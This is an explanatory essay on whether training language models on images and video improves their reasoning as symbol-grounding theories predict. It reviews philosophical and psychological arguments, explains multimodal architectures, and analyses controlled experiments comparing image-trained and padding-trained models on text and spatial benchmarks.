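# Whether training on images and video has improved AI reasoning as grounding theories predict

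## What grounding theories claim and what they predict for language models

Grounding theories in philosophy, psychology and AI research hold that a word means something to a thinker because perception or action links it to the thing it stands for, and that a mind with only words would lack this link. The dispute is old. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, while Descartes thought the pure intellect could think without the senses. It began to matter in practice when AI developers built systems that learn almost entirely from text, and then began to add pictures, sound and video. If grounding theories are right about intelligence in general, and not only about people, those additions should make the systems reason much better.

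Grounding in this sense links a symbol to what it refers to through perception or action, not only through other words. Embodiment also requires a body that acts on the world and senses the results. Training a system on a million hours of video may give it some grounding, but does not make it embodied.

### Language models and multimodal training

A language model predicts how a text will continue by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text. In an example from the philosopher David Chalmers's *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), a model puts more than 99 per cent of its probability on "dog" after "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". These pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a sequence of tokens, assigns a probability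 to every possible next token, compares this prediction with the actual next token, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to shape how the model answers.

Multimodal training adds images, audio or video to the text a model learns from. Engineers commonly cut an image into small patches and turn each patch into a token, so one network can process images and text in a single sequence. A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text.

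### The dictionary and the zebra

The modern form of the argument comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Suppose someone had to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to other signs, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would not help, so his argument seems to apply to language models too, though he made it decades before them.

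He also outlined a solution. The senses produce copies of their input, such as the many shapes a horse projects onto the retina, and a learner filters these copies down to the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything else. The word "horse" is grounded when it is attached to that filter. Once "stripes" is grounded in the same way, "zebra" can be grounded by description. Someone who has never seen a zebra, but knows that it is a horse with stripes, could recognise one on first seeing it. On this account, a fairly small number of words tied directly to perception might be enough to ground a whole language.

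Harnad's argument has two limits. First, he aimed it at symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he proposed neural networks as part of the solution. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out this narrow scope. A language model is a neural network, but its only input is symbols, so the dictionary worry still applies in a similar form, even though the original argument doesn't strictly cover it. Second, Harnad himself wrote that grounding is a problem for models of the human mind and "not for AI in general". If ungrounded symbols produced all the performance an engineer wanted, nobody would have reason to ask for more. He thought grounding might still improve performance, "especially in robotics and machine vision".

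### Thought as simulation

In Harnad's theory, perception grounds the basic symbols, and much of thinking then operates on symbols. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (2008) gives perception a role throughout thinking. In his account of grounded cognition, thinking is largely simulation, in which the brain partly re-enacts the perceptual, motor and inner states it captured during earlier experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of thinking about a dog, which partly replays what it was like to see, touch and have feelings for one. Barsalou doubts that the brain contains amodal symbols, which are symbols not tied to any particular sense, and says that if they exist, they work together with sensory representations.

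The claim covers abstract ideas too. Barsalou's 1999 paper on perceptual symbol systems grounds abstract concepts in complex simulations of physical and introspective events. This part of the claim is the most contested and matters most for AI, because if only concepts like "red" and "heavy" needed the senses, the theory would give no reason to expect pictures to help with algebra. Chalmers reads the psychological literature as showing that sensory and amodal representations both play central roles in human thought, and that the evidence strongly favours amodal ones for mathematics. He also notes that Barsalou allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts.

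### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply the argument to language models. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation *M*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that speakers use it to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. A text corpus contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller say explicitly that the amount of text makes no difference.

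Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns the statistics of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them after cutting the cable. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only return vague praise. When she begs for help fighting off a bear with some sticks, it fails because it has no idea what a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

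A less famous thought experiment in the same paper bears more directly on multimodal training. In it, a model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Bender and Koller argue that the model still could not correctly answer how many dogs in a given picture are jumping, because its training never paired words with pictures. They accept that text combined with perceptual data could teach meaning, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. On their view, then, training on captioned images should supply some of what text lacks.

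Bender and Koller also made a concrete claim about what text-only training could not do. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". Text-trained models now routinely do such sums and much harder ones. One could reply that worked sums in a corpus are a hidden form of grounding. Bender and Koller say something similar about computer code, where they count unit tests, which list a program's inputs next to its expected outputs, as partial grounding. But if ordinary documents contain grounding, the line between form and meaning no longer separates text from pictures, and the argument no longer applies to systems that learn from real text.

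### Five world scopes

Where Bender and Koller argue from a definition, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, offer a ladder. They sort language learners by the "world scope" of their data:

1. a curated corpus
2. the written internet
3. perception, such as images, sound and video
4. embodiment, where the learner acts and sees what follows
5. the social world, where language has effects on other people

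Their question "Is an orange more like a baseball or more like a banana?" shows what each level is supposed to add. A learner at the corpus level knows little more than that all three words are nouns for things one can hold. Internet text may reveal that oranges and baseballs roll. Perception might add how easily each object deforms. A learner that has handled all three can also consider that an orange is about as heavy as a baseball but has a peel, as a banana does. They expect that even a model with endless video would fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it has never thrown one.

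Bisk and colleagues stand out for saying where the benefit should appear. They expected an ideal learner at the perception level to generalise to rare cases better than any language-only system. This advantage "should manifest in existing benchmarks", though most clearly on unfamiliar practical questions, such as whether a given car will fit through a given tunnel. They also thought that the gains from training on text alone were running out. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, models of 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters (adjustable weights) had scored within a few points of one another, all under 68 per cent. A model of 175 billion parameters gained eight points but still missed about a quarter of the items. Their view was a fair reading of one benchmark in 2020, but it extrapolated from four models.

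### LeCun's byte count

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for twelve years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has given the case for sensory data its most quoted numbers. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, compares a large language model with a four-year-old child. The model learns from 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each:

3.0 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

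The child has been awake for some 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. Two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second, deliver 2 megabytes per second:

5.8 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person would need 450,000 years to read the text, and the child has matched it by looking around for four years.

The result depends heavily on the assumed figures. In slides from March 2024, LeCun (2024) estimated that the child received fifty times as much data as the language model, assuming that each optic nerve fibre carried ten bytes per second and that the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each. Eighteen months later, the estimated ratio had fallen to about 1.2. Part of the change reflects larger text corpora, but the biggest part, a factor of ten, comes from a lower guess about how much data the optic nerve carries.

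A deeper problem is that raw byte counts measure the volume of data, not the information in it. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical. By LeCun's arithmetic, an hour spent looking at a blank wall delivers 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, and teaches the child almost nothing. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) cites an estimate of 10⁷ bits per second for the capacity of human vision, close to LeCun's figure, but adds that redundancy makes the actual information much lower. It assumes a hundredfold reduction for its calculation. With that rate and reduction, the four-year-old's total drops to about 0.7 × 10¹² bytes, less than a hundredth of the text. The hundredfold figure is a guess, and text compresses too, so this does not prove that the text contains more information. It does show that similar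 byte totals are not evidence of similar amounts of information.

Even perfect compression would not settle the matter, because it would keep unpredictable details such as the exact arrangement of leaves on a tree, which help with almost no problem anyone wants to solve. LeCun agrees about the leaves, and his preferred architecture aims to discard such detail. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, an account of a talk he gave in Paris, he also grants that video is redundant but maintains that it is dense with information about how the world works. He has a point, because learners need to find regularities, and thousands of hours of experience repeat regularities such as the fact that unsupported things fall. But it is unclear which abilities these regularities improve. The house cat that plans its leaps, his favourite example of what machines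 lack, has had plenty of visual data and has become good at leaping. Children born blind receive none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes and still learn to talk and reason through touch, hearing and language.

*AI and the limits of language*, a 2022 essay by Browning and LeCun, argues that systems trained on words alone will never reach a human level of understanding, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe" (quoted by The Decoder). In a 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun called instead for world models, which take the current state of the world and an imagined action and predict the resulting state. These models would learn from images, video, audio and other noisy data. He does not expect the same benefit from feeding pictures to a language model. In the Paris talk, he argued that images "turned into tokens and mixed with text", like text itself, miss most of what matters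 about the physical world.

### Needing senses and gaining from them

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2023) distinguishes two claims that much of this debate conflates: that a being must have senses, or must once have had them, to think at all, and that senses make thinking better. Refuting one claim would not refute the other.

Chalmers challenges the claim that thinking requires senses by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental imagery. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. This description doesn't seem contradictory, so such a being is possible unless some hidden fact about thought rules it out. Chalmers considers several candidates, including the theses that every concept is partly sensory and that all thought involves the body. In each case, the evidence supports the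 thesis for some thought, but ruling out a pure thinker would require it to hold for all thought. A pure thinker could not fully possess the concept of red or know how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers calls this a brisk overview, not a decisive argument, and he does not claim that language models think.

In *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) considers whether sensing boosts thinking. He says it seems to in humans, since visual imagery can help with mathematics, but he finds the boost "surprisingly small" in language models. OpenAI tested a text-only and a multimodal version of GPT-4 on law school exams and similar tests, and the scores were typically equal or very close. Where the multimodal version did better, Chalmers suggests, its training images may simply have contained facts that the training text did not. This is thin evidence,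 since OpenAI did not publish how the training of the two versions differed. Still, the results went against what Chalmers recalls people expecting before large language models, which was that multimodal systems would beat pure text systems even on shared tasks. By March 2023, his verdict on that expectation was "not so clear".

He also argues that, in principle, a text-only model given all the image data written out as text should answer questions in text about as well as a model of similar size and design trained on the images, because a powerful model can translate between the two formats with little trouble. If he is right, sensing contributes nothing to cognitive performance beyond the information it supplies. The conclusion is limited in practice because nobody writes out the contents of a billion photographs, so images could still raise scores by supplying facts that people never bother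 to put into words. Bisk and colleagues make a similar point when they complain that shared perception lets writers leave things out.

### The case that text already carries the world

A rival view emphasizes how much people do put into words. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that language is a compressed model of the world, built collectively over many generations. Few people could invent number words, but anyone who learns a language with number words also acquires the concept of exact quantity. People without such words struggle to represent exact quantities even in a numerate society. A vocabulary contains thousands of such ready-made abstractions. A learner powerful enough to predict text well will recover the structure that produced the text, including causal and perceptual relations that many researchers thought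 impossible to learn by passive observation.

Chalmers illustrates how this could work with an enormous collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as "How do I get from here to City Hall?" and "Three stops downtown". No sentence in the collection contains the map, but the shortest way to predict all the answers is to represent the stations and their connections, which amounts to a map without the visual form. He concedes that text does not strictly entail a meaning. It does make some hypotheses about meaning much better explanations than others, and this is the only kind of support people have when they infer an external world from experience.

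Lupyan and colleagues reverse the usual expectation. They predict that non-linguistic data should suffice, and mostly work better than language, for the intelligence that other animals have, but that AI systems without language would struggle with abilities more particular to humans, such as analogy and a sophisticated grasp of other minds. They cite deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language and have difficulty with tasks about other people's beliefs and even with spatial reasoning. Some of the human evidence is correlational, and people who lose language after a stroke do not show pronounced deficits in understanding other minds. Lupyan and colleagues explain this by proposing that language matters more for developing that understanding than for using it day to day.

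The senses still matter on this view. Chalmers accepts that language models get an indirect sort of sensory grounding through text, because the people who wrote it could see and handle things. The remaining disagreement is over whether each learner needs its own perceptual contact with the world or can rely on other people's.

### Three predictions

The theories have different consequences for machines, and evidence against one consequence may leave another untouched.

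The **broad-gain prediction** is that sensory training improves reasoning in general, including on abstract problems in plain text, because abstract thought reuses what perception has taught. Bisk and colleagues come closest to asserting it, since they expected the benefit to appear in the benchmarks of 2020, and most language benchmarks then were text. Barsalou's psychology implies it for any mind built like a human one, but he allows that AI concepts can be amodal, so he is not committed to it for machines. Chalmers rejects it when the information is equal, and Lupyan and colleagues give no reason to expect it. A clean test would train two models of the same design and size on the same text, add images or video for one of them, and compare their scores on mathematics, logic and similar questions that contain no image. Equal scores, repeated at growing scale, would be strong evidence against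 the prediction, but a single null result would not be, because the training method might be at fault. In an interview with James Manyika, LeCun said that learning from video has turned out "much harder than from text" (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A positive result would also need careful interpretation, since captions add text and pictures add facts.

Harnad's footnote about robotics and machine vision is an early statement of the **selective-gain prediction**, that sensory training helps with spatial, physical and perceptual matters and little else. Chalmers's list of what a pure thinker would lack suggests the same prediction, although he is concerned more with full possession of sensory concepts than with test scores. Lupyan and colleagues could also accept it. Questions about pictures are a poor test of the prediction because a model with no image input cannot receive them. Better tests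 describe a physical situation in words or ask a model to plan a movement. If models trained on millions of hours of video did no better on these than text-only models of the same size, that would be evidence against selective gain. A reliable gain from sensory training on abstract text problems would refute it.

The **ceiling prediction** is that models without sensory grounding stop improving short of human-level reasoning. Browning and LeCun hold it outright, and Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment implies a version of it. LeCun extends the limit to language models that process images as tokens, so if vision-language models showed no broad gain at all, he could regard that as confirmation. A text-only model that reasoned at human level across the board would refute the prediction, but defenders have room to deny that any model has done so. Nobody has said at what score the ceiling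 lies, defenders can always say that the next test will be the "sufficiently sensitive" one, and critics can deny that a system has "understanding" whatever it does. The prediction can be tested only where an author names a task, as Bender and Koller did with three plus five. A strong model may also have seen images in training, in which case a defender can credit the images for its success. That defence requires the images to have improved the model's reasoning, so whether the ceiling prediction survives depends partly on the experiments that test for broad gain.

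## How images, audio and video are added to a language model

The way images are added to a model and used in training affects what an experiment on broad gain can show. A language model turns each text token into a vector, a list of numbers that the network's layers combine with other vectors in the sequence. Any data that software can convert into vectors of the right length can go into the same sequence.

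### From picture to sequence

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, set out the standard way to do this for images. Take a photo of a dog on a beach, 224 pixels high and 224 wide. Software cuts it into square patches. For an image of height H and width W and patches of P pixels a side, the number of patches is:

N = H × W / P²

Dividing the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, a red, green and blue value for every pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of the required length, then adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position. At the start of training, the position vectors carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from data.

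Dosovitskiy and colleagues built an image classifier that did not process text. Vision-language models usually use a similar network as their vision encoder. Its layers combine information across patches, so the vector for the dog's ear also reflects the rest of the dog. A small network called a projection layer then converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, these vectors go into the context like those of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). For example, the model might process the patches of the photo and then the words "A dog runs on the beach". The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5-VL's successor, Qwen3-VL, compresses each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, which would reduce the photo's 196 patches to 49 tokens.

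Audio is added in much the same way. Software usually converts a recording into a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each pitch is at each moment. An encoder turns short slices of the grid into vectors, and a projection layer converts those vectors into a form the language model can use.

Language models receive video as a series of still frames, usually sparse ones. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University with LeCun as a co-author, takes one frame per second and encodes each frame separately. *TimeLens* (2025), a paper on locating moments in video, takes two per second, and the Qwen2.5-VL encoder merges consecutive frames in pairs. Qwen3-VL adds a written timestamp before each group of frames. Sampling at such low rates misses many fast physical events. A cup knocked off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so at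 one frame per second, the training data will more often than not show the cup on the table and then on the floor, without a frame of it falling.

### Three designs

In late fusion, the design that takes the least compute, engineers attach a vision encoder to a language model already trained on text. Qwen3-VL is an example. Its developers first trained only the projection layer between the encoder and the language model, on 67 billion tokens. They then trained all the parts together on about 2.1 trillion tokens of mixed text, images and video.

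Late fusion reverses Harnad's order, in which perception comes first. The model learns language, and much of its reasoning, before it is trained on images. The image encoder has usually been trained with text too. Qwen3-VL, for example, uses an encoder from the SigLIP family, which was trained to match images with their captions.

Native multimodal pretraining trains one model from scratch on text and images together. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters, to compare designs. Some models had a separate vision encoder, while others passed image patches into the main network through a single linear layer. They call the design with an encoder "late fusion", even though they trained all of it from scratch. With the same compute, the two designs performed about equally well, though the design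 without an encoder did slightly better at small compute budgets.

The study also measured how much it helps to start from a pretrained language model. A model trained from scratch needed fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens to match one that started from a pretrained language model at predicting captions. On plain text and on documents that mix text with images, it could need as many as a trillion. Every training mixture contained images, so the study cannot show whether images helped with text.

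A third design also generates images. In Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), *Transfusion*, one network trains on two losses, a loss being the number that training tries to make small. The loss for text is the usual one for predicting the next token:

L_text = average of −log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the actual next token and p is the probability the model gave it. The loss for pictures rewards removing noise. Software compresses the image into a set of numbers x, then mixes in random noise ε:

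x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

When *a* is near 1 the picture is almost clean, and when it is near 0 almost nothing but noise remains. The model receives the noisy patches, the noise level and any text that came before, and produces an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

L_image = average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²

Training minimises L_text + λ · L_image, where λ sets how much the image loss counts. To estimate the noise in a picture of a dog partly hidden by it, the model needs some knowledge of what dogs look like. The weights that store this knowledge also process text, so training on images could plausibly improve performance on text, an effect called cross-modal transfer. The largest Transfusion model has 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion text tokens and about as many tokens from captioned images. It matched Llama 1, a text-only model from Meta, on text benchmarks.

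Tong and colleagues use a similar loss called flow matching, in which the model predicts the direction from the noise to the clean picture. They weight it three times as heavily as the text loss. Other developers replace each patch with the nearest entry in a fixed visual vocabulary. The model can then predict pictures the same way it predicts words, though the pictures lose some detail.

### When the loss covers only text

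Most vision-language models take image patches as input, but their training loss is computed only on the text they output. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this loss does not directly reward a model for preserving the information in its image tokens.

If the caption of the beach photo is "A dog runs on the beach", the picture can lower the loss only by improving the prediction of those six words. The length of the dog's shadow and the depth of its footprints don't help with that prediction, so training doesn't push the model to retain them. Across billions of examples, some captions will mention shadows and footprints, but the training signal is always limited to what somebody wrote down.

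If a model trained this way reasons no better in text, that is evidence against Bender and Koller's view, because the model was given the text paired with perceptual data that they asked for. It is much weaker evidence against LeCun's view. He thinks that learning comes from predicting how the world will change, and this model only had to predict descriptions of the world.

Adding an image loss changes what models learn about pictures. In *VIVAS*, Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without one. The image loss raised the score from 88.1 to 93.6 on a test of finding the object a phrase describes, and from 50.9 to 52.4 on a test of visual logic. The effect depended on the prediction target. In a smaller trial, scores fell on all twelve benchmarks when the model had to predict codes learned purely from reconstructing images. *Autoregressive Semantic Visual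 Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (2025) likewise found that reconstructing more abstract features helped but reconstructing raw appearance did not.

The successful targets in *VIVAS* came partly from an encoder trained on captions, so even this visual signal was partly shaped by language. Kan and colleagues tested the full model on 39 multimodal benchmarks. The gains concern perception and reasoning about pictures, and don't show whether the model also improved at abstract problems in plain text.

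### When to add images, and how many

Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, trained about 300 models to find out when images should be added to training and in what proportion. Their main models have 1.4 billion parameters and a ready-made vision encoder, and were trained with a loss computed only on text. They took saved copies of one language model from different points in its training on 4.3 trillion text tokens. They trained each copy on another 28 billion tokens that included some share of captioned images, then fine-tuned it on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. They tested the models on six vision tasks and nine text tasks, and subtracted the score expected from guessing.

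When captioned images made up 10 per cent of the training mix, both vision and text scores were higher the longer the model had first trained on text alone, up to 80 per cent of the way through text training. Adding images at that point gave vision scores about 2 per cent higher than adding them after text training had finished. Part of that advantage may come from the training schedule, because Keh and colleagues had to raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) again before training the finished model on images, which can disturb what a model has learned. In a check at 7 billion parameters, adding images about halfway through improved six of seven vision scores, but the comparison did not cover text.

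Starting from the 80 per cent copy, larger shares of images generally improved vision scores and lowered text scores, while training on captioned images alone lowered both. Keh and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 per cent images at this size. When they trained from scratch, adding images lowered both vision and text scores, and they suggest that a model needs a period of language-only training first. This fits poorly with a theory in which perception lays the foundation. However, 28 billion tokens is very little for training from scratch, and they say the trend might change with more training.

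Text scores for the recommended recipe, with 10 per cent captioned images, fell at most stages:

| Text test | Copy at 80% of text training | After training with images | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.6 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 86.0 | 83.0 | 71.0 |
| Maths word problems (MathQA) | 26.9 | 25.9 | 22.9 |
| Law school admission questions (AGIEval) | 19.4 | 27.7 | 32.5 |
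| Average above guessing, nine tests | 25.7 | 21.3 | 15.4 |

Performance got worse even on physical common sense, where the selective-gain prediction implies an improvement. It improved on the law questions, but the language model reached 28.2 on them just by finishing its text training.

Fine-tuning on any one narrow kind of task often erodes other skills. The total was also fixed at 28 billion tokens, so in the comparison of image shares every extra image replaced some text. For these reasons, the table does not show that images harm reasoning. A small share of images slightly raised text scores compared with none, which looks better for grounding theories. But the models that saw no images at this stage still went through the image fine-tuning afterwards, so none of them was a text-only model. The early images may only have made the later fine-tuning less disruptive.

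### What a fair test must hold constant

Keh and colleagues were looking for a good recipe for vision-language models, and for that purpose their comparisons make sense. A test of the broad-gain prediction has to hold more constant:

- **Ordinary text.** Both models should read the same documents the same number of times. Otherwise images can push text out of a fixed budget, or extra text can come in along with the images.
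- **Caption text.** The model without pictures should still get the captions.
- **Compute.** Keh and colleagues' encoder turns each image into 729 tokens, all of which the network has to process. Matching both text and compute therefore takes some kind of filler where the picture would be, as in *More Than Seeing* (2026), which compares real images with blank padding.
- **Starting weights.** Tong and colleagues warn that when a model starts from a pretrained language model, nobody can easily separate what it inherited from what multimodal training taught it. The same goes for a vision encoder that has already learned from captions.

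Qwen3-VL beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. Grounding theories predict such a broad gain, but any of several differences in training could explain it. Qwen3-VL was trained on about two trillion more tokens, some of them plain text, and its smaller versions also learned from the text-only answers of stronger models.

Captions are the easiest of the four to overlook. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) trained control models on the text from its multimodal runs without the pictures, and the results suggest that the change in text contributed on its own. But Tong and colleagues found that machine-written captions were further from ordinary web text than the original captions, and that models trained on them were worse at predicting text.

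Suppose a multimodal model is trained on a photo of an ostrich egg next to a hen's egg, with the caption "An ostrich egg weighs as much as two dozen hen's eggs". When later asked in text how many hen's eggs would balance three ostrich eggs, it answers 72, while a text-only model that never read the caption gets it wrong. A comparison of their scores would count this as a gain from visual training. But the weight ratio came from the caption, since the photo does not show what either egg weighs, and a text-only model given the same caption could have used it just as well.

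If the caption had been "Two eggs on a table" and the multimodal model had become better at questions about the eggs' relative size, the picture would have caused the improvement, but only by supplying a fact. A test of whether pictures improve reasoning itself would need questions that rely on facts both models have already learned.

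## Controlled tests of whether visual training improves reasoning in text

*More Than Seeing*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, comes closest to a fair test. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch. Both models in a pair had the same design and received the same text, including captions, in the same order, but only one received the images. For the other, the researchers replaced every image patch with a fixed blank token, so the caption "A dog runs on the beach" would come with as many blank tokens as the photo had patches. The two models therefore differed only in whether they received the content of the images.

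The team did this with models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. The models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. Each model trained on about 325 billion tokens, 250 billion from ordinary text and 75 billion from captioned web images and documents that mix text with pictures. No model started from a pretrained language model or used a ready-made vision encoder.

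### Loss with and without pictures

The researchers compared the two models in each pair by the relative difference in their loss:

gap = (L_pad − L_img) / L_img

L_pad is the loss of the model trained with padding and L_img is the loss of the model trained with images, so a positive gap means that the images helped. On ordinary text, the gap averaged −0.006 per cent and stayed between −0.095 and +0.128 per cent across all the model sizes and compute budgets tested. At the average gap, if the model trained with images had a loss of 2, the model trained with padding would have a loss of 1.99988. The probabilities that the two models typically give to the correct next token would then differ by about one part in ten thousand.

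On text that came with images, the gap was much larger, and it grew with compute. Among the models with the lowest loss at each budget, it rose from 3.35 per cent at the smallest budget to 8.09 per cent at the largest, roughly following a power law:

gap ∝ C^0.256

Here C is the compute spent on multimodal data. Ten times the compute multiplies the gap by 10^0.256, or about 1.8. The fit covers only a 24-fold range of compute, so nobody knows whether the trend continues beyond it.

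Most of this growing gap probably comes from having the photo available when predicting the caption, rather than from a growing benefit of grounding. A picture of a dog makes the word "dog" easier to predict, and the padding model has no picture. The growth does show that larger models get better at connecting words with pictures, which is what Bender and Koller said captioned images would allow. But if that connection also improved the prediction of text without pictures, the gap on ordinary text should have been positive, and it was practically zero.

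### Mathematics, logic and knowledge

Benchmark scores test the broad-gain prediction more directly than loss does. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which take no reasoning to predict, so a model could get better at reasoning without its loss changing much. On 15 text benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, coding, knowledge and common sense, the largest model in *More Than Seeing* averaged 46.33 when trained with images and 45.75 when trained with padding. Across the six model sizes, the difference ranged from 0.36 points in favour of padding to 0.78 points in favour of images. By comparison, increasing the padding model from 874 million to 3 billion active parameters raised its average by 9.1 points.

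Three months earlier, much the same team had published a related experiment in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens, and tested them on the same 15 benchmarks and a spatial one. At the largest model size, the average score was 44.77 without multimodal data and 45.50, 45.21 and 46.03 with increasing amounts of it. At four of the six sizes, the text-only model did slightly better than the model with the most multimodal data.

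This design is less strict, because captions come in along with the pictures. It is useful mainly because it supplies a model that trained on neither. The two studies report the same language scores for their largest model with 75 billion multimodal tokens, so it is evidently the same model. That means the studies do not replicate each other, but it also allows a three-way comparison at the largest size:

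| Text test | Text only | Captions with padding | Captions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 48.75 | 53.83 | 52.39 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 26.70 | 26.25 | 26.30 |
| Mixed hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 44.97 | 45.04 | 40.84 |
| Hard exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 24.88 | 25.49 | 27.68 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 60.24 | 58.65 | 62.95 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 78.35 | 78.62 | 77.80 |
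| Average of all 15 shared tests | 45.36 | 45.75 | 46.33 |

Results on two benchmarks could support the broad-gain prediction. The researchers tested the largest models at 13 points during training. The model trained with images beat the padding model at 12 of them on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and at all 13 on SIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions.

However, those 13 scores come from the same pair of training runs, and a run that gets ahead by luck can stay ahead. Luck probably also explains the swings in Wu and colleagues' MMLU-Pro scores at 874 million active parameters, which were 21.5 with no multimodal data, 17.3 with 25 billion tokens of it, 21.2 with 50 billion and 17.3 with 75 billion. It is hard to think of an effect of images that would go down, up and down again. If scores can move by four points for no apparent reason, a two-point lead on MMLU-Pro means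 little. The SIQA lead is also doubtful, because padding was ahead on it at 590 and 874 million parameters.

These results count against a large broad gain, though they don't rule out one of about half a point. Bisk and colleagues expected the advantage of perception to show up in existing benchmarks, but here training on images made less than a tenth as much difference as using a larger model.

### Spatial questions asked in words

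The selective-gain prediction did better. *More Than Seeing* also tested the models on 15 spatial benchmarks, all in text. In one, the model reads a description of a grid of animals and objects, a starting point and a series of moves, and has to name what is at the end of the route. At the largest size, the model trained with images scored 44.25 per cent overall and the padding model 39.87 per cent. The model trained with images was ahead at five of the six sizes, but its lead did not grow steadily with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million active parameters and 1.2 points at 874 million.

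For most of training, the benefit was smaller than the final scores suggest. The researchers tested the largest models 13 times over the course of training, and the lead over padding averaged about 1.9 points, less than half the final 4.4. Padding was slightly ahead in three of those tests.

Either figure is small compared with the effect of model size. The padding model's spatial score rose from 15.10 per cent at the smallest size to 39.87 per cent at the largest, a gain of nearly 25 points without any images. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of model size between the two largest models, the final benefit from images was about what a padding model would gain from being 1.6 times as large.

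That rise is also some evidence against the predicted ceiling on what text alone can teach about space, because the padding models' scores showed no sign of flattening out. Their largest gain, nearly 11 points, came between the two largest models, though this was also the biggest step in size. But a model that scores 40 per cent on these tests is still far from human-level reasoning, so there could be a ceiling at any higher score.

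### Where the spatial gains appeared

The researchers sorted the 15 benchmarks into six groups. During the largest models' training, images gave an average lead of 2.9 points on locating objects, 3.0 on navigation and 5.2 on planning. The average lead was within 0.6 points of zero in the other three groups, which covered spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense.

Each problem in the planning test, Blocksworld, describes blocks on a table and a target tower. The model has to write out every pick-up and stacking move in order, and one illegal move makes the answer wrong. At the end of training, the model trained with images solved 27.6 per cent of the problems and the padding model solved 21.0 per cent. On towers of five to twelve blocks, the scores were 16.6 and 13.0 per cent.

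The two models failed in different ways. Out of nearly 2,000 answers each, the padding model gave 1,121 that broke no rule but did not produce the target tower, usually because it stopped too early. The model with images gave only 523 such answers. But it broke the rules about twice as often, 882 times against 427, and many of these errors were attempts to pick up a block that had another on top of it. This is some evidence against the idea that pictures teach physical intuition, since a person who has played with blocks would know not to try this. The model's gains seem to be more in completing plans than in following the physical limits on moving blocks.

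The Blocksworld scores also changed a great deal during training. With 50 billion tokens left, the model with images scored 10.9 per cent and the padding model 10.6. With 25 billion left, they scored 21.8 and 5.9. The final lead of 6.6 points could have been almost nothing or about 16 points if training had stopped at either stage.

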